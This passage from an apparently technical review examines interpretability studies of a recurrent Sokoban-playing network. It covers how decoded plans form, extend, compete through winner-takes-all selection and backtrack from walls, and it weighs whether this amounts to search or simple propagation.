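The network also reassigned boxes to different targets. In one level, the decoded plan at first sent two boxes to the leftmost target, which was the only target one of them could reach. At the fourth and fifth ticks, the plan changed to send the other box to a target at the top right. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network predicts a box will fill its target and evaluates the consequences. A simpler mechanism might produce the same change. For example, routes that meet at a target might suppress each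 other, and the box with no alternative might have the stronger route.

Bush and colleagues show five examples of each kind and call this evidence qualitative. They designed the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and they do not report how often such changes happen in ordinary levels or how often the new plan is better. They trained the probes on activations from the last of the three ticks, so a route decoded after the first tick may be less reliable. They also did not stop the computation after the first tick to see whether the agent would have followed that route, so it may have been only a candidate.

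In another experiment, Bush and colleagues removed the agent from the board, and the network still planned routes from boxes to targets. In some of these levels, the whole plan later disappeared without any obvious failure, and no new plan replaced it. They describe this as forgetting and don't explain it. If they are right, the same network can drop a plan without evaluating an alternative.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) provide a partial check on the findings. They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the research question, but not the published results. On average, the teams' reports recovered 75.8 percent of 11 listed findings and 63.9 percent of the four about how plans form, which include the finding that the network revises infeasible or inferior routes. The reports missed another of the four, that plans grow from both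 boxes and targets. If no report received credit for that one, more than half must have received credit for revision, even if they all received credit for the other two. This is weak support, because the original paper may have been in the training data of some of the AI models.

### Steering the agent through its plan

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the plan that the probes decode. They built 25 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 25 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long path. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each type. When the researchers did not intervene, the agent took the short path.

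The intervention used the probe's own weights. At each square of the short route, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the activations g:

g′ = g + w_never

They also added the vector for the right direction at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained, random probes, scaled to a similar length.

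| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

For the agent's path, results with random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points. Some random vectors must therefore have worked fairly often, but the trained vectors were much more reliable. The researchers marked only the start of the long route, and in their examples the decoded plan then contained the rest of it, so the network builds on the decoded steps as well as acting on them. This is good evidence for a plan, but it doesn't show that the network compares routes, because a network that only spreads them from square to square would respond to the intervention in the same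 way.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on a separately trained DRC network. They used standard levels from the hardest Boxoban set and edited the plan only at the agent's or box's current square. Changing a box's planned direction had the intended effect in 49.3 percent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously trapping the box. For the agent's direction, the corresponding figures were 7.1 and 20.7 percent.

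The low figures for the agent are consistent with the 98.8 percent that Bush and colleagues found, because their levels offered a ready alternative and their intervention covered a whole route. But the low figures suggest that on difficult levels the box routes are the main plan and the agent's path mostly follows from them.

When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a poor route on the network, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This too is revision, but the network may not have evaluated and rejected the poor route. The researchers point out that they had edited the activations at only one square, so those at other squares still contradicted the direction they had imposed.

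### Looking for a comparison between plans

Taufeeque and colleagues then looked for signs that the network ranks plans. Training requires the DRC to output a single estimate of future reward for the current position. If the network also compared routes by value, the grid might contain a separate estimate for each route.

Probes with access to the whole board explained 97.7 to 99.7 percent of the variance in the overall estimate. Probes at single squares explained 41.0 to 79.2 percent, and the researchers found no pattern suggesting that these probes gave the values of different plans. The whole-board probes were probably just counting the squares the agent would step on, because each step incurs a penalty and path length largely determines the reward.

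The other test used A*, a classical search algorithm. A* repeatedly expands the position with the lowest sum of the cost of reaching it and the estimated remaining cost. The number of positions it expands indicates how hard a level is for this kind of search. According to the paper's text, this number did not correlate with the number of thinking steps the DRC needed, although the plot's caption mentions a weak correlation. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer optimal solutions.

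Neither result rules out search. A network could compare routes by letting them compete locally, without storing a value for each. The A* result is evidence against a search that examines positions one by one in a similar order, but the DRC updates the whole board at once. If it extended many routes in parallel, the time it needed would depend mainly on the length of the routes rather than on the number of positions A* expands. Breadth-first search that adds a whole layer of cells per step would behave this way, but so would a wave that spreads without comparing routes.

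Taufeeque and colleagues were also cautious, concluding with low confidence that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. They said it might search with a different heuristic, and that their remaining evidence fits both search and the gradual refinement of a plan by heuristics. They did see decoded plans change. In one level, the probe first predicted that a box would go down and right, but the network later revised this plan. But they found no evidence that it held both plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them.

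Two of their other levels show that revision can be unhelpful or fail to happen. In the first, the agent could reach a box by two equally good paths. It took three steps along the right-hand path, then went back to the start and took the left-hand one. Nothing had blocked the first path, so the change only added steps. In the second, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target and never solved the level. Some mechanism reassigned the boxes in the examples by Bush and colleagues, but networks of this type do not resolve every such conflict.

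### Pausing before acting

Six extra thinking steps raised the success rate of Taufeeque and colleagues' network by 4.7 percent on medium levels, and the benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. The agent could solve some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels, which often made the level unsolvable. With more time, it placed the first boxes later and solved the level.

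The benefit of extra thinking time changes over training. *Planning Behavior in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) found that it emerges early, then slowly fades on easier levels but not on harder ones. Bush and colleagues compared versions of their agent from the first 50 million training steps. The versions whose plans could be decoded more accurately also solved more additional levels when given extra time, which suggests that the ability to form plans and the ability to use extra time develop together.

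The agent sometimes creates extra time for itself. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it would walk in a circle without touching a box and return to where it had started, even though every step costs a penalty. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. If the agent paces because its plan is unfinished, its plan should be worse than usual when a cycle begins and improve faster during the cycle. On hard levels, the researchers found both:

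| | During cycles | Other steps at the same point in a game |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the decoded box plan at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain in F1 per step (percentage points) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Squares added to the plan per step | 2.03 | 1.37 |

Two interventions in *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) support this explanation. When the researchers forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. They also replaced individual cycles with waiting steps of the same length, which removed 82 percent of the cycles. In at least 60 percent of levels, the agent then followed the same path as before for at least 30 steps.

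In a further experiment, new networks were trained with the option to stand still at a lower penalty than moving. The lower the penalty, the more often they stood still, while the total number of steps spent on cycles and waiting stayed roughly constant. Most of the pacing therefore seems to be a learned way of delaying an irreversible push, with a minority of accidental cycles. However, any process that needs several ticks to finish a route would benefit from such a delay, even one that only adds to the route.

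### Why a plan can improve without search

Suppose a box has to travel 20 squares, and a network fills in the route from both ends. It adds one correct square at each end per tick and never removes any. After t ticks, precision is 1 and recall is 2t/20, so the F1 score for the route is 0.46 after three ticks, 0.75 after six and 1 after ten. The decoded plan improves steadily, although the network has considered only one route.

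The rise that Bush and colleagues measured over 15 ticks is therefore about as likely under propagation as under search, so it should do little to distinguish them. Taufeeque and colleagues found that plans get longer with extra thinking steps, which fits simple extension particularly well. But averages could hide many replacements, so these results do not show that the network only extends its plans.

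Newer Sokoban agents show the same improvement. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) compared two recurrent networks that make only one pass through their layers per move. They set the probes so that about 93 percent of the predicted agent moves were correct, then measured how many of the actual moves the probes found. The four-layer network started with a more complete plan, but the two-layer network caught up within a few moves and performed almost equally well. The shallower network seems to have spread the same work over more moves, which it could do whether that work was search or propagation.

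Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Actor*, built a transformer that applies the same block of layers repeatedly and stops when its preferred action is stable. The design drives its internal state towards a fixed point. On Boxoban, probes predicted future optimal pushes better after each loop, and in games that it won, the network ran more loops when more pushes remained. The probes avoid the weakness of the F1 scores because they compare the internal state with optimal play instead of the agent's own later moves. Such a network could still learn to search as it settles, but settling alone would also produce better plans after more loops.

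A network can have a decodable plan without recurrence. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a non-recurrent network with separate layers and could predict its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5 percent. The plan improved through the early and middle layers, but the network had to plan from scratch after every move.

The individual revisions remain the better evidence for search, though some are more informative than others. A local rule can detect that a box route runs into a wall, because the fault is visible at that square. In the corridor level, the box would have stopped the agent from reaching a square where it later had to stand. Detecting this requires some information about the consequences of the push, although the network could have learned to recognise the shape of such corridors without simulating anything. A useful experiment would give the agent a second route to that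 square without changing the corridor. If the network evaluates the consequences, it should then keep the short box route, whereas a rule that only recognises the corridor would still reject it.

Bush and colleagues did not run this test. Their steering experiments changed the plan directly and did not identify what normally causes a revision. Finding the cause requires tracing the activations and weights that extend and suppress routes, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in 2025.

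## How the Sokoban network extends and chooses paths

The DRC's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with 32 in each of its three layers. Each channel covers the whole board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that many channels store future moves. In a channel for pushing right, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. A route is a chain of active squares, each leading to the next, and anyone who knows which direction each channel represents can read the route without a probe.

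### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of the same paper, sorted all 96 channels by hand:

| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | the direction in which a box will leave a square |
| Agent movement | 10 | the direction in which the agent will leave a square |
| Combined paths | 29 | moves in two or more directions |
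| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the path channels. Some mark a move with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one, and many are offset from the board by a square or two. These differences don't cause problems, because later weights can compensate for them.

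The channels for box and agent movement divide further into short-term channels, which predict moves over roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels, which predict moves from about 10 to 50 steps ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a square where the move later happens has a higher activation than a square where it does not. Together the channels scored above 95 percent up to 50 steps ahead.

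The network needs both short-term and long-term channels because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. Suppose one box will soon go right from a square, and another will later go down from it. The short-term channel for "right" holds the first push, and the long-term channel for "down" holds the second. Once the first box has gone, the "down" activation moves into a short-term channel.

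The researchers traced this transfer to the way each layer computes its output. If we ignore the small contribution of older memory, the activation h of a channel at one square is approximately

h = o · tanh(μ + i · j),

where μ is a constant and i, j and o are gates, which are weighted sums of nearby activations squeezed into a fixed range. The j gate lies between 0 and 1. While the short-term "right" channel is active, it pushes the j gate of the short-term "down" channel towards 0, which keeps that channel quiet. When the right push is over, the gate opens and the waiting "down" step comes through.

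### Evidence that the channels hold the plan

To find out where the network keeps its long-range plans, Taufeeque and colleagues removed what some channels had accumulated over earlier moves. They replaced these channels' state with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. The channels could therefore still carry anything the network can work out in a single step.

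Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Because the first group is larger, the researchers also tried it on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3 percent. Most of the accumulated plan therefore seems to be in the path channels, though the other channels also hold something useful.

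Experiments in controlling the agent also supported the hand-made labels. In 10,000 positions from ordinary levels, the researchers edited the labelled channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels succeeded in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent for the group's 2024 probes. Editing the agent channels succeeded in 53.2 percent, compared with 20.7 percent for the probes. The agent channels affect behaviour only when the agent is not pushing a box, but the test also included positions where it was.

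They think the probes did worse because they had learned to give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This does not lower a probe's accuracy, but an intervention that uses the probe's weights partly changes the wrong channels.

### How a route grows

The network's encoder, which turns the picture of the board into activations, starts route segments at boxes, targets and the agent. Some of its filters respond to a target a few squares away in a particular direction, so they can activate the first squares of a route immediately.

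Small grids of weights called kernels then lengthen the segments. A kernel determines how activations at a square and its neighbours affect that square at the next layer or tick. Linear plan extension kernels continue a segment in the same direction. If a square is active in the "right" channel, a forward kernel activates the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. A backward kernel activates the square to the left, from which a push to the right would bring a box to the active square.

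The process is easiest to follow in a straight corridor of eight squares. The agent is on square 1, the box on square 2 and the target on square 8, so the box has to go right from squares 2 to 7. Let a_n be 1 if the "right" channel is active at square n and 0 if not. A much simplified version of the network's rule is:

a_n becomes 1 if a_{n−1} + a_n + a_{n+1} − 2s_n ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise.

The stop signal s_n is 1 at the agent, the target and any wall, and 0 elsewhere. If the encoder activates squares 2 and 7, the channel develops like this:

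| Update | 1 (agent) | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At the first update, square 3 becomes active because square 2 was active, and square 6 because square 7 was. Squares 4 and 5 become active next, joining the two segments. Squares 1 and 8 also have an active neighbour each, but their sums are 1 − 2 = −1, so they stay at 0. Further updates change nothing.

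In the real network, activations vary in strength, but the stopping mechanism is similar. Negative contributions at walls and targets cancel the positive ones from the extension kernels. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues examined, the encoder also contributed negative activation at the agent and at the square to the left of a box, which kept the route from extending behind the box.

Routes with corners need turn plan extension kernels. If square 8 were a corner and the target lay below it, the "right" activation at square 7 would produce some "down" activation at square 8. The turn kernels also work backwards, from "down" at the corner to "right" at the square before it. Their weights are much smaller than those of the linear kernels, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the slides for a talk on this work,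 Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues add that turns appear near walls and where a route meets squares active in a perpendicular direction.

The corridor example is pure propagation. No square ever loses its activation, and the rule never considers a second route.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the extension kernels as part of a transition model because they encode how each push changes a box's position. The model is incomplete, however, since the network does not represent the state of the whole board and extends each box's route separately. A classical search program would move a box, update the whole board and then compute which moves had become possible.

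### When routes become too long

Levels larger than those in training show what happens when extension fails. Taufeeque and colleagues tested the network on a zigzag level that they could enlarge by adding longer alleys. The network's final layer fits only the original 10×10 boards, so they used a 135-parameter probe to read the next action on larger ones.

The network solved the zigzag up to 15×15 squares but failed on larger ones. The path activations weakened as the route grew, so the segments faded before they met. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the channels by 1.2, the network solved zigzags up to 25×25. This supports the account of extension, because those weights carry the routes. Scaling other sets of weights worked less well.

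A larger factor of 1.4 made the network unreliable. On one 40×40 level, the planned route got stuck in a loop, and the activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step. Such changes would not be evidence that the network was comparing routes, although they would look like constant revision to someone who watched only the decoded plan.

### From box routes to the agent's next move

Bush and colleagues had suspected that the network plans box routes first and adds the agent's movements afterwards, and the weights support this. An agent channel for "down" copies the box channel for "down", shifted up by one square because the agent has to stand there to push. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which connect the agent to the box it will push.

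Other channels then pick out the move planned at the agent's current square and spread it over the whole grid, where the final layer reads it. Researchers edited the channels that pick out the move, and the agent took the action they intended in 98.9 percent of cases.

After the move, the encoder detects the agent and boxes in their new positions. The filters that detect them often have the opposite sign to the plan, so they erase the step the agent has just taken.

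### Choosing between directions

On an open board, segments can grow from the same box in several directions. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no evidence that the network held two plans at once or had a mechanism for choosing between them. In 2025, they found both in a level where a box had two equally good routes to its target, down and then right or right and then down.

Both routes were visible by the second tick, and the "down" and "right" channels had similar activations at the box's square. Four ticks later, "down" dominated there. This happened because, at any square, each direction's short-term channel reinforces itself and inhibits the others through negative weights, so a slightly stronger activation gradually suppresses the others. Engineers call this winner-takes-all selection.

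Some arithmetic shows how small a lead is enough. Let d and r be the activations for "down" and "right" at the box's square. Suppose that each update multiplies an activation by s and subtracts c times the rival's activation:

d′ = s·d − c·r
r′ = s·r − c·d

Subtracting and adding the two equations gives

(d′ − r′) / (d′ + r′) = [(s + c) / (s − c)] · (d − r) / (d + r).

The average weights in the trained network are about 0.5 for self-reinforcement and 0.2 for inhibition. With these weights, the gap between two competing activations, as a share of their total, grows by a factor of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, at each update. If "down" starts with 52 percent of the total and "right" with 48 percent, the activation for "right" falls below zero at the fourth update. The real network has several competing channels and other inputs, so this example only illustrates the kind of process involved.

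In the level with equal routes, one route gained the lead through a built-in bias: the "down" channel reinforces itself more strongly than the "right" channel does. To test whether inhibition was what eliminated the other route, Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the two box channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so they can store a step for later even when another direction is winning.

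The network probably was not revising a plan when part of the losing route disappeared. It had not settled on either direction while both were about equally active, so the routes are better described as candidates than as commitments. If so, the trained network selected between candidates without undoing a step, as breadth-first search does.

The researchers report that in this level the routes kept growing for two ticks after the network made its choice at the box's square, but elsewhere they say the mechanism fixes a direction once a valid route exists along it. The network may sometimes choose before the routes are finished, in which case it is comparing promising partial plans rather than complete ones.

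### How the selection mechanism appears in training

Taufeeque and colleagues also examined saved copies of the network from its two billion training steps. For each copy, they averaged the weights by which the short-term box channels reinforce themselves (self) and the weights between different directions (cross), and computed

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|).

The result was about −1 during the first 10 million steps, when both kinds of weight were close to zero. It then rose quickly, reaching +1 at about 19 million steps, less than 1 percent of the way through training.

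This measure makes the change look more sudden than it was, because it equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, however small the weights are. The weights had the right signs by 19 million steps but kept growing for the rest of training. The researchers did not report when the inhibition became strong enough to decide between routes. The timing fits the results of Bush and colleagues, whose separately trained agent developed decodable plans and began to benefit from extra thinking time within its first 50 million steps.

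The structure also appears in other networks. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, mainly by whether a channel predicted a kind of move with an AUC above 95 percent. On the original network, this method identified the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7 percent against hand-made labels.

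All four networks had short-term and long-term channels, with 21 to 28 channels for boxes and 6 to 8 for the agent. All had similar forward and backward extension kernels, and most showed clear winner-takes-all weights. The comparison covered channels and weights but did not repeat the ablations, so it is better evidence that the parts recur than that they always have the same effect. The networks also shared one design, and a transformer trained on Sokoban might solve the game differently.

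### The longer path

The network usually picks the shortest route for a box. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this happens only because short routes take less time to connect. They suspected that the network does not store and compare the length or total penalty of each route, even though the agent loses 0.1 points per step and so would benefit from comparing them.

The researchers tested this on a level with two routes from a box to a target, one of 13 steps and one of 7. Before the network began, they wrote most of both routes into its memory, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both, then kept the 13-step route and suppressed the 7-step one. The longer route had a higher activation when it reached the target, which the researchers attribute to the linear extension kernels.

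When the researchers left the long route three squares from connecting and the short route two, the network chose the short route. Moving the end of the long route by one square reversed the choice, although the complete routes were the same lengths as before. The network seems to favour the route that connects first or, if both connect at about the same time, the one with the stronger activation.

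The experiment used one level and memory contents that the network might never have produced on its own. Testing the network on a mirror image of the level, or on a level where the short route approaches the target in a straighter line, would show how much the result depended on the layout. Still, the two conditions differ so little that a stored preference for short routes could not easily explain the results.

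### Does connecting first count as evaluation?

Search requires considering several plans and picking the best. In the level with equal routes, the network meets the first condition, at least for two plans. In informal notes on individual channels, the researchers also describe a second-layer channel that is active on all possible paths to targets and is "probably doing search" in the first steps of a level. Whether the network meets the second condition depends on whether a plan's arriving early and strongly counts as a criterion for being the best.

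Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the path activations resemble a value function. Targets contribute positive activation and obstacles negative, the kernels carry both along a route, and the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation. But the activations do not estimate reward, because they leave out the penalty for each step. In the slides for their talk, Taufeeque and colleagues are more cautious than in the paper, calling the activations "sort of a value function".

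Given the two unfinished routes, Dijkstra's algorithm would compare their total lengths, 11 + 2 and 5 + 2, and choose the shorter. Breadth-first search without a record of distances would behave much more like the network. Starting from the same unfinished routes, the search would reach the target along both at the same step and need another rule to break the tie. If one route had three squares left and the other had two, the search would choose the one with two left.

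The longer-path experiment therefore shows that the network doesn't add up path lengths, but it doesn't show that the network isn't searching. In breadth-first search, the first route to connect is always a shortest one, so the algorithm can choose that route without comparing lengths. Anyone who counts this method of choosing as evaluation in breadth-first search should count it in the network too, though it is less reliable there because the network's routes grow more readily in straight lines than around corners and have a fixed bias toward some directions.

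This kind of evaluation can detect whether a box has a route to a target, but not whether pushing the box along that route will make the rest of the level impossible. In the corridor level that Bush and colleagues studied, the network replaced the short route, whereas a rule that kept the first route to connect would have kept it.

The network must therefore have some way to weaken a route that connects but has bad consequences. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that learned heuristics do this by adding activation to a route or subtracting it, and that this involves some of the unlabelled channels, which seem to matter more on difficult levels. They have not worked out what these heuristics compute. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes makes the network choose a different plan for no apparent reason, and the new plan is not always the best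 one. This suggests that at least some of the heuristics respond to local patterns on the board rather than calculating the consequences of a push.

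## How the Sokoban network abandons a blocked path

The Sokoban network often selects a direction at a square before the route beyond that square is complete, and some of these directions lead to a wall. Taufeeque and colleagues found that when this happens, negative activation travels back along the route and erases it, and another route then grows from an earlier square. They call this a form of backtracking. They traced the change to particular channels and weights and then interfered with its apparent cause, which Bush and colleagues did not do for the revisions they observed.

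### The backtrack level

To isolate the process, the researchers used a custom level of 20×20 squares, which they named the backtrack level. Much simplified, the part that matters looks like this:

```
 D3 - o - o - o - D2
                  |
                  o
                  |
box - o - o - o - D1
                  |
                  o
                  |
                target
```

D3 is a wall square. One route grows forwards from the box. Another grows backwards from the target, adding squares that the box would have to come from. So when the backward route extends upwards, the plan is for the box to move down, and when it extends left, the plan is for the box to move right.

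At D1, the backward route can continue up (the "down" channel) or turn left (the "right" channel). The linear extension kernels activate "down" far more strongly than the turn kernels activate "right", so "down" wins the competition between directions and the route continues straight up, which is the wrong branch. It meets a wall at D2, turns left, and continues in the "right" channel until it meets another wall at D3.

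The activation at D3 now becomes strongly negative and spreads towards D2, erasing the route, and the "down" activation at D1 weakens. "Right" can then become active at D1. The backward route grows to the left from there and joins the route from the box, which completes a correct plan.

In the slides by Taufeeque and colleagues, both routes are visible at tick 3 (counting from zero), the backward route has reached the wall at D3 by tick 16, and the correct plan is in place by tick 28. The retreat and the new connection therefore happen within 12 ticks, during which the network would normally make four moves. The agent may be walking during this time, so the sequence of events does not prove that the wall caused the revision.

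### How the same weights extend and erase a route

The negative activation comes from the gates in the formula for a channel's activation, h = o · tanh(μ + i · j). On open squares, i and o both help a route grow. On wall squares such as D3, the o gate of the "right" channel is strongly negative, which reverses the sign of the activation. For example, if μ is 0 and a growing route makes i · j equal to 0.8, the tanh term is about 0.66. The activation would then be about 0.40 on an open square with an o of 0.6, and about −0.60 on a wall square with an o of −0.9.

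The extension kernels then carry the negative value along the route. A kernel multiplies its input by fixed weights, so it passes on negative values as well as positive ones. The backward kernel built the stretch from D2 left to D3, and the forward kernel erases it from D3 back to D2. When a forward-growing route hits a wall, the kernels swap roles, and the backward kernel carries the negative value back towards the box.

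A toy rule shows how one calculation can do both jobs. Suppose that each square's new activation is the average of its own activation and that of the square to its left:

a_n′ = (a_n + a_{n−1}) / 2.

The wall on the left stays at −2, and the three squares of the route start at 1.

| Update | Wall | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −0.50 | 1 | 1 |
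| 2 | −2 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −1.63 | −0.50 | 0.63 |
| 4 | −2 | −1.81 | −1.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | −2 | −1.91 | −1.44 | −0.50 |

The squares turn negative one after another, starting next to the wall. The same rule can also make a route grow, so erasing needs no separate instruction. If the left end held +2 instead and the three squares started at 0, the activations would be 1, 0 and 0 after one update and 1.5, 0.5 and 0 after two.

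Once "down" has weakened at D1, it no longer suppresses "right". The stretch between the target and D1 is still active, so the turn kernels can presumably activate "right" from it again, as they did the first time. The network does not need to look up an alternative in a list to make this switch either.

### Forcing the wall signal to be positive

To test whether the negative activation causes the retreat, the researchers replaced the activations at the wall squares near D3 with their absolute values. By tick 28, the unaltered network had found the correct plan, but the altered network planned to push the box right, through the wall.

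However, the intervention both removes the negative signal and puts positive activation on the wall, which the extension kernels can carry further. Setting the activations to zero would separate these effects. If the network still kept the bad branch, the negative signal would be necessary for the retreat. If the branch faded anyway, something else would be contributing.

A converse experiment would be to write a negative value onto an open stretch of a good route. If the network then abandoned that route for another, this would show that the negative value is enough to cause backtracking, even without a wall.

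To test whether the result held beyond one custom level, Taufeeque and colleagues also applied the intervention to transitions, drawn from 512 levels, in which the network was pruning part of a route. Forcing activations in the long-term channels to be positive prevented the pruning in 85.1 ± 5.0 percent of cases. Doing the same in the short-term channels prevented it in 48.9 ± 3.3 percent.

The gap is much larger than the margins of error. Winner-takes-all selection, which operates only among the short-term channels, probably explains much of it. A planned step can disappear from a short-term channel because another direction has become stronger at the same square, even without a negative signal from a wall. The "right" channel that the researchers altered in the backtrack level is long-term, so their worked example comes from the group where the intervention is more reliable.

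In about half of the short-term cases, the planned step disappeared despite the intervention. In some of these cases, the negative signal may have reached the route in a way the intervention did not block. But if competition between directions caused many of the disappearances, much of this network's plan revision is not backtracking in the narrow sense, because no dead end triggered it.

The percentages also apply only to moments when the network was already dropping part of a route. They do not measure how often this happens in ordinary play, or how many levels the network would fail if it could not drop parts of routes. Researchers could disable the negative signals for whole games and measure the solve rate, but the result would be hard to interpret because the same signals also stop routes from growing through walls.

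### Fading and looping on large boards

The network trained only on 10×10 boards, and the backtrack level has four times as many squares. The researchers chose unusual levels like this one to show a single mechanism clearly. The small probe that chooses actions on large boards predicts the network's next action with only 77.9 percent accuracy. The probe partly determines whether the agent solves a large level, but it does not affect the routes themselves.

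Backtracking is easy to see in a long dead end, but a 10×10 board has little room for one. A wrong branch there may be only a few squares long, and competition between directions might remove it before a signal has to travel far. The 512-level experiment suggests that negative signals matter more widely, but the full sequence of retreat and resumption is clearest on a board the network never trained on.

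The network solves the backtrack level at 20×20 but fails on the enlarged 30×30 and 40×40 versions. On the 40×40 version, the route fades after 10 to 15 squares, much as it did on the large zigzag levels. Fading probably affects backtracking twice, since the route has to reach the wall and the negative signal then has to travel back to the choice point.

If each square passed on, as an illustrative figure, 90 percent of the activation it received, 35 percent of a signal would remain after 10 squares and only 4 percent after 30. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 would raise the factor from 0.9 to 1.08, so the signal would no longer fade. In the real network, the same strengthening that let it solve larger zigzag levels also let it solve the backtrack level at sizes up to 40×40.

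The network also failed to backtrack on a 40×40 level when the researchers multiplied the weights by 1.4, because it could not leave the loop that formed and explore other paths. This may be because a route that curves back into itself does not end at a wall, so no new negative signal appears to erase it. If each square also passes on more activation than it receives, the loop can sustain itself without a box or target. Depth-first search avoids such loops by never entering a cell it has already visited.

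The weights were altered after training, so the loop is little evidence of how often the original network gets stuck. It suggests that the network has no general method for detecting that a plan is making no progress, and its known failure signal comes from obstacles.

### The resemblance to dead-end filling

An earlier experiment suggests that a network can send negative signals back from dead ends without ever trying a route. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes this 2023 work, which led to the Sokoban studies. The experiment used a recurrent convolutional network, which updates every square using its neighbours, much as the DRC does. The network learned to mark the path between two points in 9×9 mazes and was then run on a 33×33 maze. During training, it ran for a random number of iterations before its answer was due, which rewarded methods that work quickly.

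The outputs over 40 iterations suggest that the network works as follows:

- It marks the two endpoints as positive and the dead ends as negative.
- Both kinds of mark spread along the corridors.
- At a junction, the spreading waits until marks have arrived from all but one of the corridors.
- If all of these marks are negative, the junction becomes negative and the negative mark continues into the remaining corridor. If one is positive, the junction becomes positive.

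This works because each maze has exactly one path between any two squares. The evidence is only pictures of the output, so it is weaker than the evidence about the Sokoban network, where interventions support the proposed mechanism.

Both networks erase a blocked corridor by moving a negative value back from the dead end, square by square, to a junction. This order of erasure cannot distinguish dead-end filling from backtracking, because both can produce it. In the ten-cell maze described earlier, depth-first search dropped L3, L2 and L1 in the same order that dead-end filling closed them.

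The two networks differ in what they do before the erasure. The maze network starts from all the dead ends at once and waits at junctions until it has enough information, so it never adopts a blocked corridor as part of its answer. At D1, the Sokoban network favours one direction without waiting, extends the route that way and later has to withdraw it. Choosing early can save time when the choice is right, but the network has to undo wrong choices.

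The similarity weakens one argument for search. Erasing the path requires only local updates and no comparison between plans. Any argument that the Sokoban network searches has to be based on the whole sequence, including the early choice and the switch to another branch.

### The five questions applied to the backtrack level

In the backtrack level, the partial plan is the set of active squares in the path channels. These channels are the right thing to watch because editing them changes what the agent does. Until the end, the plan has two pieces, one attached to the box and the other to the target.

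It is harder to say whether the network had committed to the bad branch. The branch was at the target's end of the plan and had not yet joined the route from the box. An agent that had to move at tick 16 would probably have followed the route near the box, so the branch might not have affected its next move. By that standard, the branch was only a candidate. But the network already favored "down" over "right" at D1, and the route up to D2 and on to D3 depended on that choice. Breadth-first search would have kept extending both branches, whereas here one branch suppressed the other. That is probably as much commitment as a distant part of an unfinished plan can have.

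The evidence that a failure caused the change is stronger, although it is unclear how far the network detects the failure as an event. The abstract by Taufeeque and colleagues describes negative values at obstacles, which could be there before any route arrives. The gate formula suggests the signal may also depend on the route. If μ is small and no route has reached the wall, the tanh term is close to zero, so even a strongly negative o gate produces little signal. Measuring the activation at D3 before and after the route arrives would show whether the wall is marked in advance or the collision creates the signal.

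Either way, the signal concerns only the square where the route is blocked. It cannot explain why the network gave up the short route in the corridor level that Bush and colleagues studied, because that route did reach a target.

The network then resumed planning from an earlier choice point. It kept the stretch between the target and D1 and built the new branch onto it. A process that discarded its plan and started again would have lost that stretch too, so the backtrack level is a much better example of backtracking than the cases in which a whole plan disappeared.

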